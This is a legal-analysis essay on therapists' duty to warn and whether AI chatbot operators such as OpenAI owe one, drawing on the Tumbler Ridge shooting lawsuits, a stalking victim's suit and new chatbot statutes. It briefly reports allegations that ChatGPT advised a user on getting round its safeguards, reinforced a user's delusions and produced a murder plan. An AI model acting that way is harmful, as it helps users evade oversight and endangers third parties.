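- In Oregon, the therapist may disclose the threat but generally doesn't have to. An exception covers patients on supervised release, over whom the provider has some control.
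- In Maine, the therapist has no duty. The state's highest court considered it "socially undesirable" to expand psychiatrists' liability for harm to third parties.

A law that permits therapists to warn protects those who do from a patient's claim for breach of confidence, but it may not protect a therapist who stays silent if the victim's family sues. In a state with no rule, a therapist could be sued for warning or for staying silent.

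In Kuszler and Price's survey, nearly all states with a duty to warn limited it to serious, imminent and explicit threats against people the therapist can identify. Therapists could usually fulfil it by warning the victim, telling the police or having the patient committed to hospital.

Many therapists don't know which rule applies to them. When Pabian and colleagues asked psychologists to pick the statement that best described their own state's law, 76% chose the wrong one, though only 10% had said they were unsure of their duties. Many believed they had to warn people even when the patient seemed unlikely to act. A therapist who makes this mistake may break confidentiality when the law requires her to keep it.

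### Suicide

In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to suicide. Tammy Bellah had died by suicide while she was a psychiatrist's outpatient, and her parents argued that he should have told them how serious her condition was. The court held that *Tarasoff* required disclosure only to prevent a violent assault on someone else.

Its main reason was that such a duty could harm treatment. Patients often talk to psychiatrists about their families, and they might stop if psychiatrists had to report suicidal thoughts to those families. The balance of interests also differs from that in *Tarasoff*, because the patient whose confidence would be broken is also the person whose life is at risk.

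A therapist still has a duty to a suicidal patient. The *Bellah* court accepted that a psychiatrist who knows a patient is likely to attempt suicide must take reasonable precautions as part of the patient's treatment. The parents lost, however, because they had sued too late. If Ana told a therapist that she would end her life tonight, the therapist might have to see her immediately, make a safety plan with her or arrange for her to go to hospital. Calling her brother could be part of good care, but under *Bellah* he would have no claim merely because the therapist hadn't warned him.

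*Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* notes that in some jurisdictions a suicide threat can also trigger a duty to warn.

The law requires even less of people who aren't therapists. Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a large church near Los Angeles, received counselling from its pastors. After a suicide attempt in 1979, he told two of them in hospital that he was sorry he had survived. The pastors told no one, assuming the staff knew about his state of mind. He died by suicide shortly after leaving hospital, and his parents sued the church.

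In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's highest court held that pastors who had counselled Kenneth Nally had no legal duty to prevent his suicide or refer him to a psychiatrist. They did not have the kind of control over him that a hospital has over a patient, and he had been seeing doctors. The judges worried that liability would discourage people from offering religious or unpaid counselling, which many people in distress rely on. They also noted that the state had exempted clergy from its licensing rules for therapists.

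So a confession of suicidal thoughts doesn't by itself create a duty, even for someone who regularly gives advice about personal problems. The rule protects volunteers and friends as well as pastors. Its drawback is that the two pastors had no legal reason to pass on something that could have changed how the hospital or Nally's family treated him.

### When a therapist may speak

A therapist who has no duty to call Ana's brother may still be allowed to. The main federal privacy rule for American health care, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to most doctors, therapists, hospitals and health insurers. It permits disclosure in two situations that matter here.

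The Doctors Company's *Mental Health Practitioners* quotes official guidance that allows a provider to disclose even psychotherapy notes in an emergency. The provider must believe in "good faith" that the disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat to the patient or someone else. The recipient must be reasonably able to help, such as the police, a relative or the person under threat.

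The second concerns relatives and friends involved in the patient's care. A provider can share relevant information with them if the patient agrees or doesn't object when given the chance. If the patient is incapacitated or the situation is an emergency, the provider can share it if they judge, as a professional, that doing so is in the patient's best interests.

Under the emergency rule, Ana's therapist could call her brother even though she had never named him as a contact. If Ana had said her brother was violent, the therapist could call her sister instead. But HIPAA doesn't require either call, and it doesn't override stricter state laws, which The Doctors Company describes as common. Connecticut allows disclosure to protect the patient as well as other people, while some states allow it only for threats to others.

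Canada's highest court has also allowed disclosure without imposing a duty to warn. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a defence lawyer sent a client charged with aggravated sexual assault to a psychiatrist, who learned that the man planned to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in one area of Vancouver. Lawyer-client privilege, one of the strongest forms of confidentiality in law, covered the psychiatrist's report. The court still allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the danger because it was clear, serious and imminent.

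The Canadian judges accepted an identifiable group of victims, whereas the court in *Thompson* found a threat to the children of a neighbourhood too vague. The broader Canadian standard makes sense if the aim is to permit disclosure rather than to punish silence. A psychiatrist who is allowed to speak can alert the police to a danger facing hundreds of women without having to find and warn each of them.

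### Did the duty cost lives?

Decades after Clark's dissent, the economist Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States had adopted different rules at different times, so Edwards used a fixed-effects model to compare each state with itself before and after a change in the law, with other states used to account for national trends.

Suppose two states each have 10 homicides per 100,000 people. One adopts a mandatory duty and its rate falls to 9, while the other adopts nothing and its rate falls to 8.5. The first state's rate fell by 0.5 less than the second's, and in the model, that difference is the estimated effect of the law.

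Edwards estimated that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 per 100,000 people, which would mean about 40 more homicides a year in a state of 10 million. His explanation, which is close to Clark's, is that patients who fear exposure may forgo treatment that would have kept them from violence. Therapists may also contribute by avoiding dangerous patients, as some in Washington said they were doing after *Volk*.

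The estimate passed Edwards's own robustness checks, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. If it is right, about one homicide in 21 in the states with a mandatory duty would not have happened without the law. The psychiatric epidemiologist Jeffrey Swanson's widely cited estimate is that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4% of violence in the United States. Therapists also treat many people without a serious mental illness, but for Edwards's estimate to be right, lost therapy would still have to explain a surprisingly large share of all homicides.

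Another problem is that many states adopted these rules in the 1980s and early 1990s, when crack cocaine and gang violence pushed homicide up and then down at different speeds in different places. A model that allows for national trends doesn't remove these local differences. Econometricians have shown since 2014 that models of this type can give wrong estimates when states change their laws at different times, because early adopters serve as the comparison for later ones. The result also depends on sorting states into categories that legal scholars still disagree about.

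The law can deter patients from seeking therapy only if they also have some idea of what it requires. Most psychologists in Pabian and colleagues' survey got their own state's rule wrong, and patients are unlikely to know it better. Patients may instead react to what a therapist tells them about confidentiality at the first appointment, which could vary more between therapists than between states.

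Edwards's finding concerns mandatory duties, so it is at most an argument against requiring therapists to warn. A legislature that accepted the finding could still permit them to. How therapists warn may also matter. Those who discussed a warning with the patient beforehand have reported that it didn't harm the relationship or even helped it, while warnings without such a discussion tended to damage it.

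An earlier study, Edwards (2013), *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, found about 9% more teenage suicides in states with these laws, but no effect among adults. The laws are mainly about threats to other people, so they would put a suicidal teenager off therapy only if the teenager misunderstood them or came to distrust therapists more generally. That is possible, since a 15-year-old who hears that a therapist "sometimes has to tell people" may not ask what about. But an effect found only in teenagers could also be due to chance or to something else that changed in those states.

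## Do AI companies owe a duty to warn?

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether the operator of an AI assistant must warn anyone about a dangerous user. Plaintiffs in dozens of lawsuits are now asking courts to decide. Most of the suits concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by a young woman whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had already banned.

### From the ban to the shooting

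In June 2025 OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to tell the police. According to Lior, the company's threshold required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, and OpenAI decided her messages didn't meet it. It banned the account but didn't call the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

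On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and took her own life.

Since the ban, OpenAI has changed its published rule from saying that it "may" tell the police about threats to other people to saying that it does. The rule is still company policy, which OpenAI can change, and it doesn't cover self-harm.

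Both versions require the danger to be imminent. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so the employees may have been right in June that no attack was imminent and still have failed to report someone who went on to kill. The plaintiffs therefore have to show either that OpenAI misjudged the messages or that it was careless in setting the threshold.

In the spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the account. He thereby conceded that alerting them would have been right, but not that the law required it.

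### What the plaintiffs claim and what OpenAI answers

Survivors, witnesses and victims' families have sued OpenAI in California, where it is based. The victims and families accuse it of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Witnesses announced 30 of the suits in early September. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that David Eby, British Columbia's premier, blamed OpenAI for those suits because it had walked away from mediation.

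The province filed its own suit in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. The suit alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended reporting Van Rootselaar to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, Weichel (2026) quotes a passage that reads, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy."

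OpenAI's first response, in September, was to ask for the dismissal of dozens of claims on the ground that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replied that OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States. An American judge could still end up applying Canadian law, which could affect the result. In *Smith v. Jones*, Canada's highest court allowed a psychiatrist to disclose a danger but didn't require it.

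OpenAI also denies that it had a duty at all. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes a motion in which the company denies having the "special duty to warn" that applies to a psychotherapist when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

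In its motion, OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's replies and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs argue that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer versions, said she would switch to another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. These points matter much more for the claim that ChatGPT helped her than for the claim that OpenAI should have called the police in June.

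The public will soon be able to check some of these accounts. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chats entirely secret, though she allowed narrow redactions, for example of guidance on making weapons. Her order doesn't decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn or how much of the complete logs will come out. Until now, much of what outsiders knew about the chats came from the magazine Mother Jones, which relied partly on unnamed sources.

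| Point | Who says so | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the first account and didn't alert the police | OpenAI and the plaintiffs | Established |
| Van Rootselaar opened a second account | OpenAI and the plaintiffs | Established |
| Reviewers recommended a police report and leaders refused | British Columbia | Alleged |
| A call could have prevented the attack | British Columbia | Alleged, and hard to prove |
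| ChatGPT advised her on getting round its safeguards | Mother Jones | Reported, not tested in court |
| ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 prompts | OpenAI | The company's own count |

### A woman who reported her former partner

A suit filed against OpenAI in April 2026 comes closer to *Tarasoff*, because the plaintiff, suing as Jane Doe, is someone the user had allegedly singled out. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes her complaint at length in *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*.

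Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former partner, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The next day an employee reviewed the account, decided the deactivation was a mistake, and restored his access. According to Doe, the chats named people he was stalking, including her, and one was titled "Violence list expansion".

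In November she reported him to OpenAI by name. She wrote that he was using ChatGPT to produce clinical-looking psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling," but she alleges that it did nothing. Police arrested him in January, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. By April he was being released from a mental health facility because of a procedural failure.

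One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, the rule under which someone who lends a car to a drunk driver can be liable for the crash. Another is failure to warn about the product. Doe argues that OpenAI should have disclosed that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, which is a different obligation from telling her that a particular man had put her on a list.

Her emergency application also asked the court to make OpenAI cut the man off and notify her if he tried to use ChatGPT again, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026). On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). No later ruling seems to be public. A temporary order like this prevents harm until the court can hear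 more, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI owed her a warning in August.

The law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that most of Doe's claims will succeed. Her harm seems to be emotional distress without physical injury, and courts seldom award damages for this in negligence cases. He also sees a conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts have repeatedly rejected negligence suits over films, songs and video games that supposedly inspired violence, and he thinks the same principle should cover what a chatbot writes.

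The free-speech objection is strongest against Doe's claims about ChatGPT's replies. It is much weaker against a complaint that OpenAI's employees read a stalker's list and warned nobody on it, because that complaint doesn't depend on what ChatGPT said to him.

### Flags without a response

Parents of two people who died by suicide also accuse AI companies of failing to act on content their own systems had flagged. In *Gavalas v. Google*, filed in March 2026, a father alleges that Google flagged his son Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. He claims that Google never restricted the account, even after Jonathan uploaded pictures of knives and a video of himself crying. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the 2025 case that preceded ChatGPT's parental controls, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but that the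 company neither ended the conversations nor told anyone.

Lior thinks that 38 flags, combined with earlier cases of chatbot users coming to harm, could be enough to support a claim. That depends on what triggered the flags, because a system with a low threshold might flag a heartbroken user or a crime novelist about once a day. The court would need to know what Jonathan wrote each time and whether any employee read it.

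### The argument for a duty

Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, argues for a narrow duty to protect or warn. One attraction, for her, is that it would spare courts the debate over whether an AI model is a defective "product". They could ask what the company's staff knew and did, as in any negligence case. To win on this basis, a plaintiff would have to establish five points:

1. The operator knew, or should have known, that the user was dangerous.
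2. The operator had a special relationship with the user or the victim.
3. The victim was foreseeable.
4. A warning could have prevented the harm.
5. Operators can bear the burden of giving such warnings.

The fourth point is technically about causation, which a plaintiff has to prove even where a duty exists, but it also matters for whether a duty is worth creating.

### What did the company know?

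OpenAI's employees had read about Van Rootselaar's violent scenarios, so the company can't argue that it was unaware of them. Lior considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because classifiers flagged the content and people reviewed it. Other cases are less clear. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and the company answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

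OpenAI cites the 1,800 refusals to show that ChatGPT behaved well, but a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI's technology detected something wrong each time. The plaintiff's argument is weakened because a refusal only appears on the user's screen, so nobody at OpenAI knew about the conversation unless the company also passed it to an employee.

A company can also know what a user wrote without knowing whether she is dangerous. Lior concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and asks how developers or moderators could have the necessary expertise. The *Tarasoff* court held therapists to the ordinary skill of their profession. Content reviewers have no comparable professional standard, so a court would have to invent one.

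A court could avoid this problem by limiting the duty to cases where staff had actually concluded that someone was in danger, which is close to what Justice Mosk wanted in *Tarasoff*. Under that rule, British Columbia's allegation about the review team would be crucial. If the reviewers recommended calling the police, then people at OpenAI had recognised the danger and their managers overruled them. If the staff debated the case and agreed that it fell below the threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty, even if their judgement was poor.

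### Is a chat a special relationship?

A therapist examines a patient, plans treatment and can sometimes start the process of committing the patient to hospital. OpenAI can change what its model writes and close an account, but it can't detain anyone, and it can't always keep someone from using ChatGPT, as Van Rootselaar's second account shows.

On the other hand, some users tell ChatGPT more than they tell any therapist, and OpenAI keeps the transcript. Doe accuses the company of practising psychology without a licence. If a court agreed with her, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that its relationship with users is nothing like a therapist's. But a user's confiding in ChatGPT is probably not enough to create a duty. In *Nally*, the court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man owed him no duty to prevent his death.

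Lior argues that a duty to warn would in one way suit AI companies better than therapists, because technology companies have weaker obligations to keep users' secrets. A therapist who gives a warning has to break a strong promise of confidentiality.

But the more a court stresses how little privacy users are owed, the less an operator resembles a therapist, whose relationship with a patient created the duty in *Tarasoff*. This doesn't defeat her argument, because the law also recognises special relationships without confidentiality, such as a parent's with a young child. Those relationships usually rest on control, though, and OpenAI has little control over its users. Weak legal protection for chats also doesn't mean that users care little about their privacy.

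A plaintiff may not need a special relationship if the company helped to create the danger. A bystander who overhears a man make a threat on a train has no duty to warn, but someone who encouraged him to make it may have one. This is why the Tumbler Ridge families care so much about what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, and why Doe's complaint dwells on her former partner's delusions. But this argument again raises Volokh's free-speech objection, as well as the question of whether the user would have done the same without the chatbot.

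### Whom could the company have warned?

California's statute limits a therapist's liability to threats against reasonably identifiable victims, and OpenAI invokes the same limit in its motion. Nothing made public so far shows that Van Rootselaar named her victims to ChatGPT in June 2025. If she didn't, OpenAI could have told the RCMP about her but could not have warned the students. A therapist in that position would probably not have been liable under *Thompson*, which involved a threat to an unnamed child in a neighbourhood. Under Washington State's *Volk* ruling, however, a jury might decide whether people at her school were foreseeable victims.

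Lior expects many AI cases to have this problem, because users often write about violence in general terms. Doe's case is an exception, because OpenAI had her former partner's chats in August and her own report, with both names, in November. A North Carolina suit from November 2026 may also involve a known target. It alleges that ChatGPT gave a woman with delusions about her husband a "personalized plan" to murder him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

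By November, Doe was herself telling OpenAI that her stalker was dangerous, so she had little need for a warning from the company. A warning would have been most useful in August, when she may have known about the harassment but not about the list. The other people he allegedly named may not have known about the harassment or the list.

### Could a warning have worked, and at what price?

A warning at the time of the ban would have given the RCMP eight months to visit Van Rootselaar, talk to her family and ask about guns. That might have prevented the attack on her family and the town. But police who get a tip about a teenager's violent scenarios, without a target or a date, may also visit, find the teenager calm and leave. In *Tarasoff*, the campus police released Poddar even though they had a psychologist's letter about a planned killing.

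The Florida analyst whom OpenAI reported to the FBI in March had named both a victim and a deadline, which gave the police something to act on. Warnings seem most likely to work when it is easiest to identify who is in danger. This is an argument for a narrow duty, though it is little comfort to people in Tumbler Ridge.

The burden depends on how broad the duty is, and a broad duty would lead an AI company to report far more harmless people than a therapist with 30 patients would. Suppose that one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users writes something violent that a cautious lawyer would want to report. At that made-up rate, a duty that covered all of them would require 9,000 reports a week, about 600 times as many as OpenAI made between July and September, when it averaged about 15 a week. Most of the additional people reported would be harmless.

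The narrow duty Lior proposes would begin with conversations that automated systems have already flagged. OpenAI already pays people to read such conversations and calls the police about some of them, so the additional burden on it would be modest. A two-person company that runs an assistant on someone else's model might have no reviewers, and a court would have to decide how much to expect of it.

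Lior warns that a broad duty might also push companies into surveillance that violates the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A company that searches private chats because the law forces it to might count as acting for the government. If so, Carl could ask a criminal court to exclude the messages that revealed his threat.

### A reason not to look

If a company is liable only for dangers it knows about, it has a reason to avoid learning about them. Suppose Carl types the same threat into two assistants. The first operator scans its users' chats, and an employee reads the threat, but nobody calls the police. The second operator scans nothing. If Carl then attacks his former partner, the partner can use the first operator's records as evidence against it but has very little evidence against the second, even though the second was more careless.

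Lior recognises this incentive but argues that courts would probably reject wilful blindness now that the evidence of serious harm is so clear. She may be right about an operator that turns off its monitoring soon after a lawsuit and explains its reasons in an email. But wilful blindness usually means strongly suspecting a particular fact and avoiding confirming it. An operator that scans nothing knows that some of its millions of users are dangerous, but it doesn't suspect Carl in particular. A court could hold it liable only by finding that operators must monitor their users, which is a much larger duty than the one Lior proposes.

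Such an operator could also have a good reason for not looking. Many people want messaging services whose providers cannot read their messages, and some will want assistants that work the same way. A judge would find it hard to tell whether a company chose not to look in order to protect its users' privacy or to avoid liability.

An operator could avoid knowing about threats without going that far, by keeping the classifiers and getting rid of the human reviewers. The classifiers would still flag Carl's threat and make the assistant answer more carefully, but no employee would ever read it, so a duty that begins when a person has reviewed the chat would never apply. Users might welcome the change, since fewer strangers would read their conversations.

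A court could close this gap by requiring operators to have a person review the most alarming flags. Dropping the reviewers would then be evidence of carelessness. The rule would still not apply to an operator that never scanned chats, but few large operators are likely to choose that, because they also monitor chats to catch fraud, stop misuse and improve their models. OpenAI has made more use of its monitoring since the shooting, although the lawsuits show how its own records can be used against it.

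### Carl's threat

Suppose an OpenAI employee has read Carl's message, which names his former partner and says he intends to hurt them. The company knows about the threat, and the victim is identifiable. A warning could easily help, because the partner could stay with friends or ask a court for protection. One more phone call would be a small burden. Four of the five points favour the partner, so the case would largely depend on whether a court saw a special relationship between OpenAI and Carl.

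Small changes to the facts would weaken the case for a duty to warn. If Carl gives only a first name, OpenAI might have to search months of his chats to find out who is in danger. *Tarasoff* suggests that a therapist can't ignore a victim who is easy to identify, but this search would intrude on Carl's privacy far more than reading the threat alone. If Carl presents the threat as a scene from a novel, an employee may reasonably dismiss it. If only a classifier has processed the threat, the partner has to argue that someone at OpenAI should have read it.

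Under its policy, OpenAI would call the police about Carl if it found the threat credible and imminent. Calling the police might not be enough if a court held OpenAI to a therapist's standard. California gives therapists a safe harbor when they make reasonable efforts to warn both the police and the victim, but OpenAI's published account mentions only the police.

### Why Ana's case is legally harder

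Ana threatens nobody else, so the main reason for the duty in *Tarasoff*, protecting other people from a patient, doesn't apply. In *Bellah*, a California court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, and courts are unlikely to require more of a software company than of Ana's doctor.

Ana's case is simpler than Carl's in one respect, because OpenAI deals directly with Ana but has no connection with Carl's former partner. In 2018, California's highest court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class, partly because students depend on them for a safe environment. A lawyer for Ana's family could argue that she depended on ChatGPT in a similar way that night.

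But OpenAI might satisfy a duty to take care of Ana without telling her brother, by replying well, referring her to a crisis service and refusing to help her harm herself. Most of what the Gavalas and Raine families say about intervention is also about what the companies should have done inside the conversation. The argument for telling someone else is stronger for a 16-year-old, because parents are already responsible for their child and are the obvious people to call.

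Lior would consider extending the duty to cover self-harm, with warnings going to the authorities or designated relatives depending on the user's age and situation. In April, she suggested that even adults might need to name an emergency contact. OpenAI launched Trusted Contact less than three weeks later.

The feature may have changed OpenAI's legal position. Someone who volunteers to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if people relied on the offer. British Columbia points out that OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as safe, but it would be hard to show that anyone in Tumbler Ridge relied on OpenAI to call the police. Ana's brother has a stronger case because he accepted an invitation, and he may have stopped ringing her every evening because he expected to hear from OpenAI if she was in danger. If her message then sat unread until morning, he could argue that the company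 had failed to do what it offered.

OpenAI's warning that users shouldn't rely on Trusted Contact alone would help its defence, though no court appears to have considered such a case. An operator could rule out this legal risk by never offering alerts.

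## What do statutes require or allow chatbot operators to do?

American states have been passing chatbot laws while courts consider whether operators owe anyone a warning. These laws require operators to tell suicidal users where to find help, but they don't appear to require operators to alert anyone else, with one partial exception in California.

### A hotline number for the user

Under California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a typical statute, an operator may offer a companion chatbot in the state only if it has a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. Under the protocol, the operator must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The operator must also publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per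 violation.

If Ana wrote to such a chatbot, the operator could comply by showing her the 988 crisis line number. The annual report would count the referral but would not record whether she called.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to detect and address suicidal thoughts and to refer users to crisis services, according to the law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. All the laws in the survey require a crisis referral, and the survey mentions no duty to notify a parent, a friend or the police. A survey can miss an unusual clause, but Orrick also describes a duty to refer users to crisis services.

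The statutes in Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover users who talk about harming others or about imminent violence. If Carl made his threat to a chatbot in Connecticut, the operator would have to respond, but the referral would go to Carl, and his former partner would not learn of the threat. The referral might help Carl if he is frightened by his own thoughts.

Some of these laws may not apply to a general assistant. California's definition covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts those used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It probably covers ChatGPT. But MultiState reports that most laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, including virtual assistants. So in some states, OpenAI may be acting voluntarily if it refers Ana to a hotline.

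### When does a user "express" suicidal thoughts?

California requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define them. Connecticut instead requires "clinical best practices and expertise", which Hanson, writing for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, thinks may be just as ambiguous. Neither phrase makes clear whether a student who jokes that his exams make him want to die has expressed suicidal thoughts. Hanson knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside clinical settings. An operator therefore has to choose its own threshold without knowing whether regulators will accept it.

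California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington let individuals sue chatbot operators, so a court may decide after a death what the operator should have noticed. The safest choice for the operator is to set a very low threshold for responding to signs of risk, which does little harm when the only response is to show the user a hotline number.

Alerting the student's mother requires stronger evidence than a referral does, so a legislature couldn't create a sensible alert law just by replacing "refer" with "notify" in one of these statutes. It would also have to define a much higher degree of danger.

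The vague wording also makes the annual reports hard to interpret. If an operator's referrals double, more of its users may be suicidal, or the operator may have made its classifier more sensitive. Hanson adds that the reports will leave out people whose hints the system missed.

### California's notice to parents

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Its main duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

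Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, is weaker. If an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a user under 18, it must do at least one of two things:

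- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could expose the child to serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so
- give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or a similar helpline

An operator can therefore comply by adding a button that calls 988. It must notify a parent only once it knows from the conversations that the child has seriously self-harmed or died, and then only if this is practicable and it hasn't already done so.

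If a 15-year-old writes that she will end her life that night, the operator can offer her the helpline without telling her parents. But if she writes that she has seriously hurt herself, the operator must try to reach a parent, even if no parent has linked an account.

The exception for dangerous parents covers only Monday's notice. If the operator gave no notice on Monday because her father beats her, the only test on Tuesday is whether notifying a parent is practicable. The operator could try to reach her mother instead, or argue that notifying a violent father isn't practicable, but the legislature should have repeated the exception for Tuesday's notice.

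Earlier drafts were stricter. In April, a parallel bill would have required notice to a linked parent within 24 hours if the account showed a "substantial risk" of harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). By late June, SB 1119 set a 12-hour deadline, according to the committee's *SB 1119* (2026). These drafts defined harm so broadly that it included financial loss and discrimination, so parents could have received urgent notices unrelated to any crisis. Narrowing the trigger made sense, but letting operators offer a helpline instead of notifying a parent was a much bigger concession, because it removed the guarantee that a parent would hear in time. The parallel bill went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026).

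OpenAI supported SB 1119 and already alerts linked parents. It may still have to change how it does so, because its help page doesn't mention telling the teenager about an alert. Families can sue over harm caused by a faulty crisis protocol, but only public prosecutors can enforce the later duty to notify a parent. The penalties for violating that duty are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

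The first duty also begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent, which gives operators another reason not to look for threats. Neither duty covers a 17-year-old who threatens someone else.

### Bills in Congress

The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025, would go further than California. It would tie every minor's companion chatbot account to a parent's account and require the operator to inform the parent immediately of any conversation involving suicidal thoughts. This would reach parents who would never have linked an account themselves. But because the bill doesn't require the threat to be credible or imminent, parents would get many false alarms, and some alerts would go to the person the teenager most fears.

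A month later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act, which would instead bar minors from AI companions, so there should be no conversations with them to report. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced its Safe Social Media Act in June 2026 through the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill covers chatbots that people can use to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, including one that resembles friendship or therapy.

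Section 51 applies when a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human.

This is more demanding than the American laws. An operator couldn't refer Ana at three in the morning to a line that opens at nine. For Carl, it would have to find a service that is open at that hour and suits a man thinking of attacking his former partner, which may be difficult.

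The interruption could also do harm. The bill doesn't specify how long the interruption must last or whether the conversation may continue afterwards. If Ana has told nobody else and doesn't want to talk to a stranger, ending the chat could leave her with no one to talk to. Since the section covers any expression of suicidal thoughts, a cautious operator might also cut off people who are in no danger.

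Section 52 requires operators to take any further measures set out in government regulations for the same situations. The wording is broad enough that a future government might try to use it to make operators alert the police or relatives. Parliament would then have approved the power without debating who should be told or on what evidence.

Under section 58, each operator must submit a digital safety plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, and publish a version of it. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police that a user may kill or seriously injure another person. It must also state how many notifications the operator made, which agencies it notified and in what circumstances.

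The words "if any" mean that an operator need not have any criteria, and one that does can set the threshold where it likes. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, mentioned Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before a parliamentary committee, but the bill as introduced wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the attacker to the police.

Disclosure could still change what companies do. OpenAI announced more than 200 police referrals in three months without giving a breakdown, whereas the Commission would learn which agencies OpenAI had contacted and why. The public would learn less, because published plans must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything that could prejudice an investigation. Operators may also withhold trade secrets and confidential technical information, and a company might argue that this exemption covers its exact threshold for notification.

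The bill is not yet law. On 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. If the bill passes, the Commission would still have to be set up from scratch. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who said this would take 12 to 18 months or more, citing the government's own estimates.

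### American privacy law: the police before the brother

An operator that wants to send an alert the law doesn't require has to check whether privacy law permits it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when companies that carry or store people's messages may disclose them. It has two exceptions that could cover an alert:

- *Consent.* The company may disclose the contents of a message to anyone if the sender or the recipient consents.
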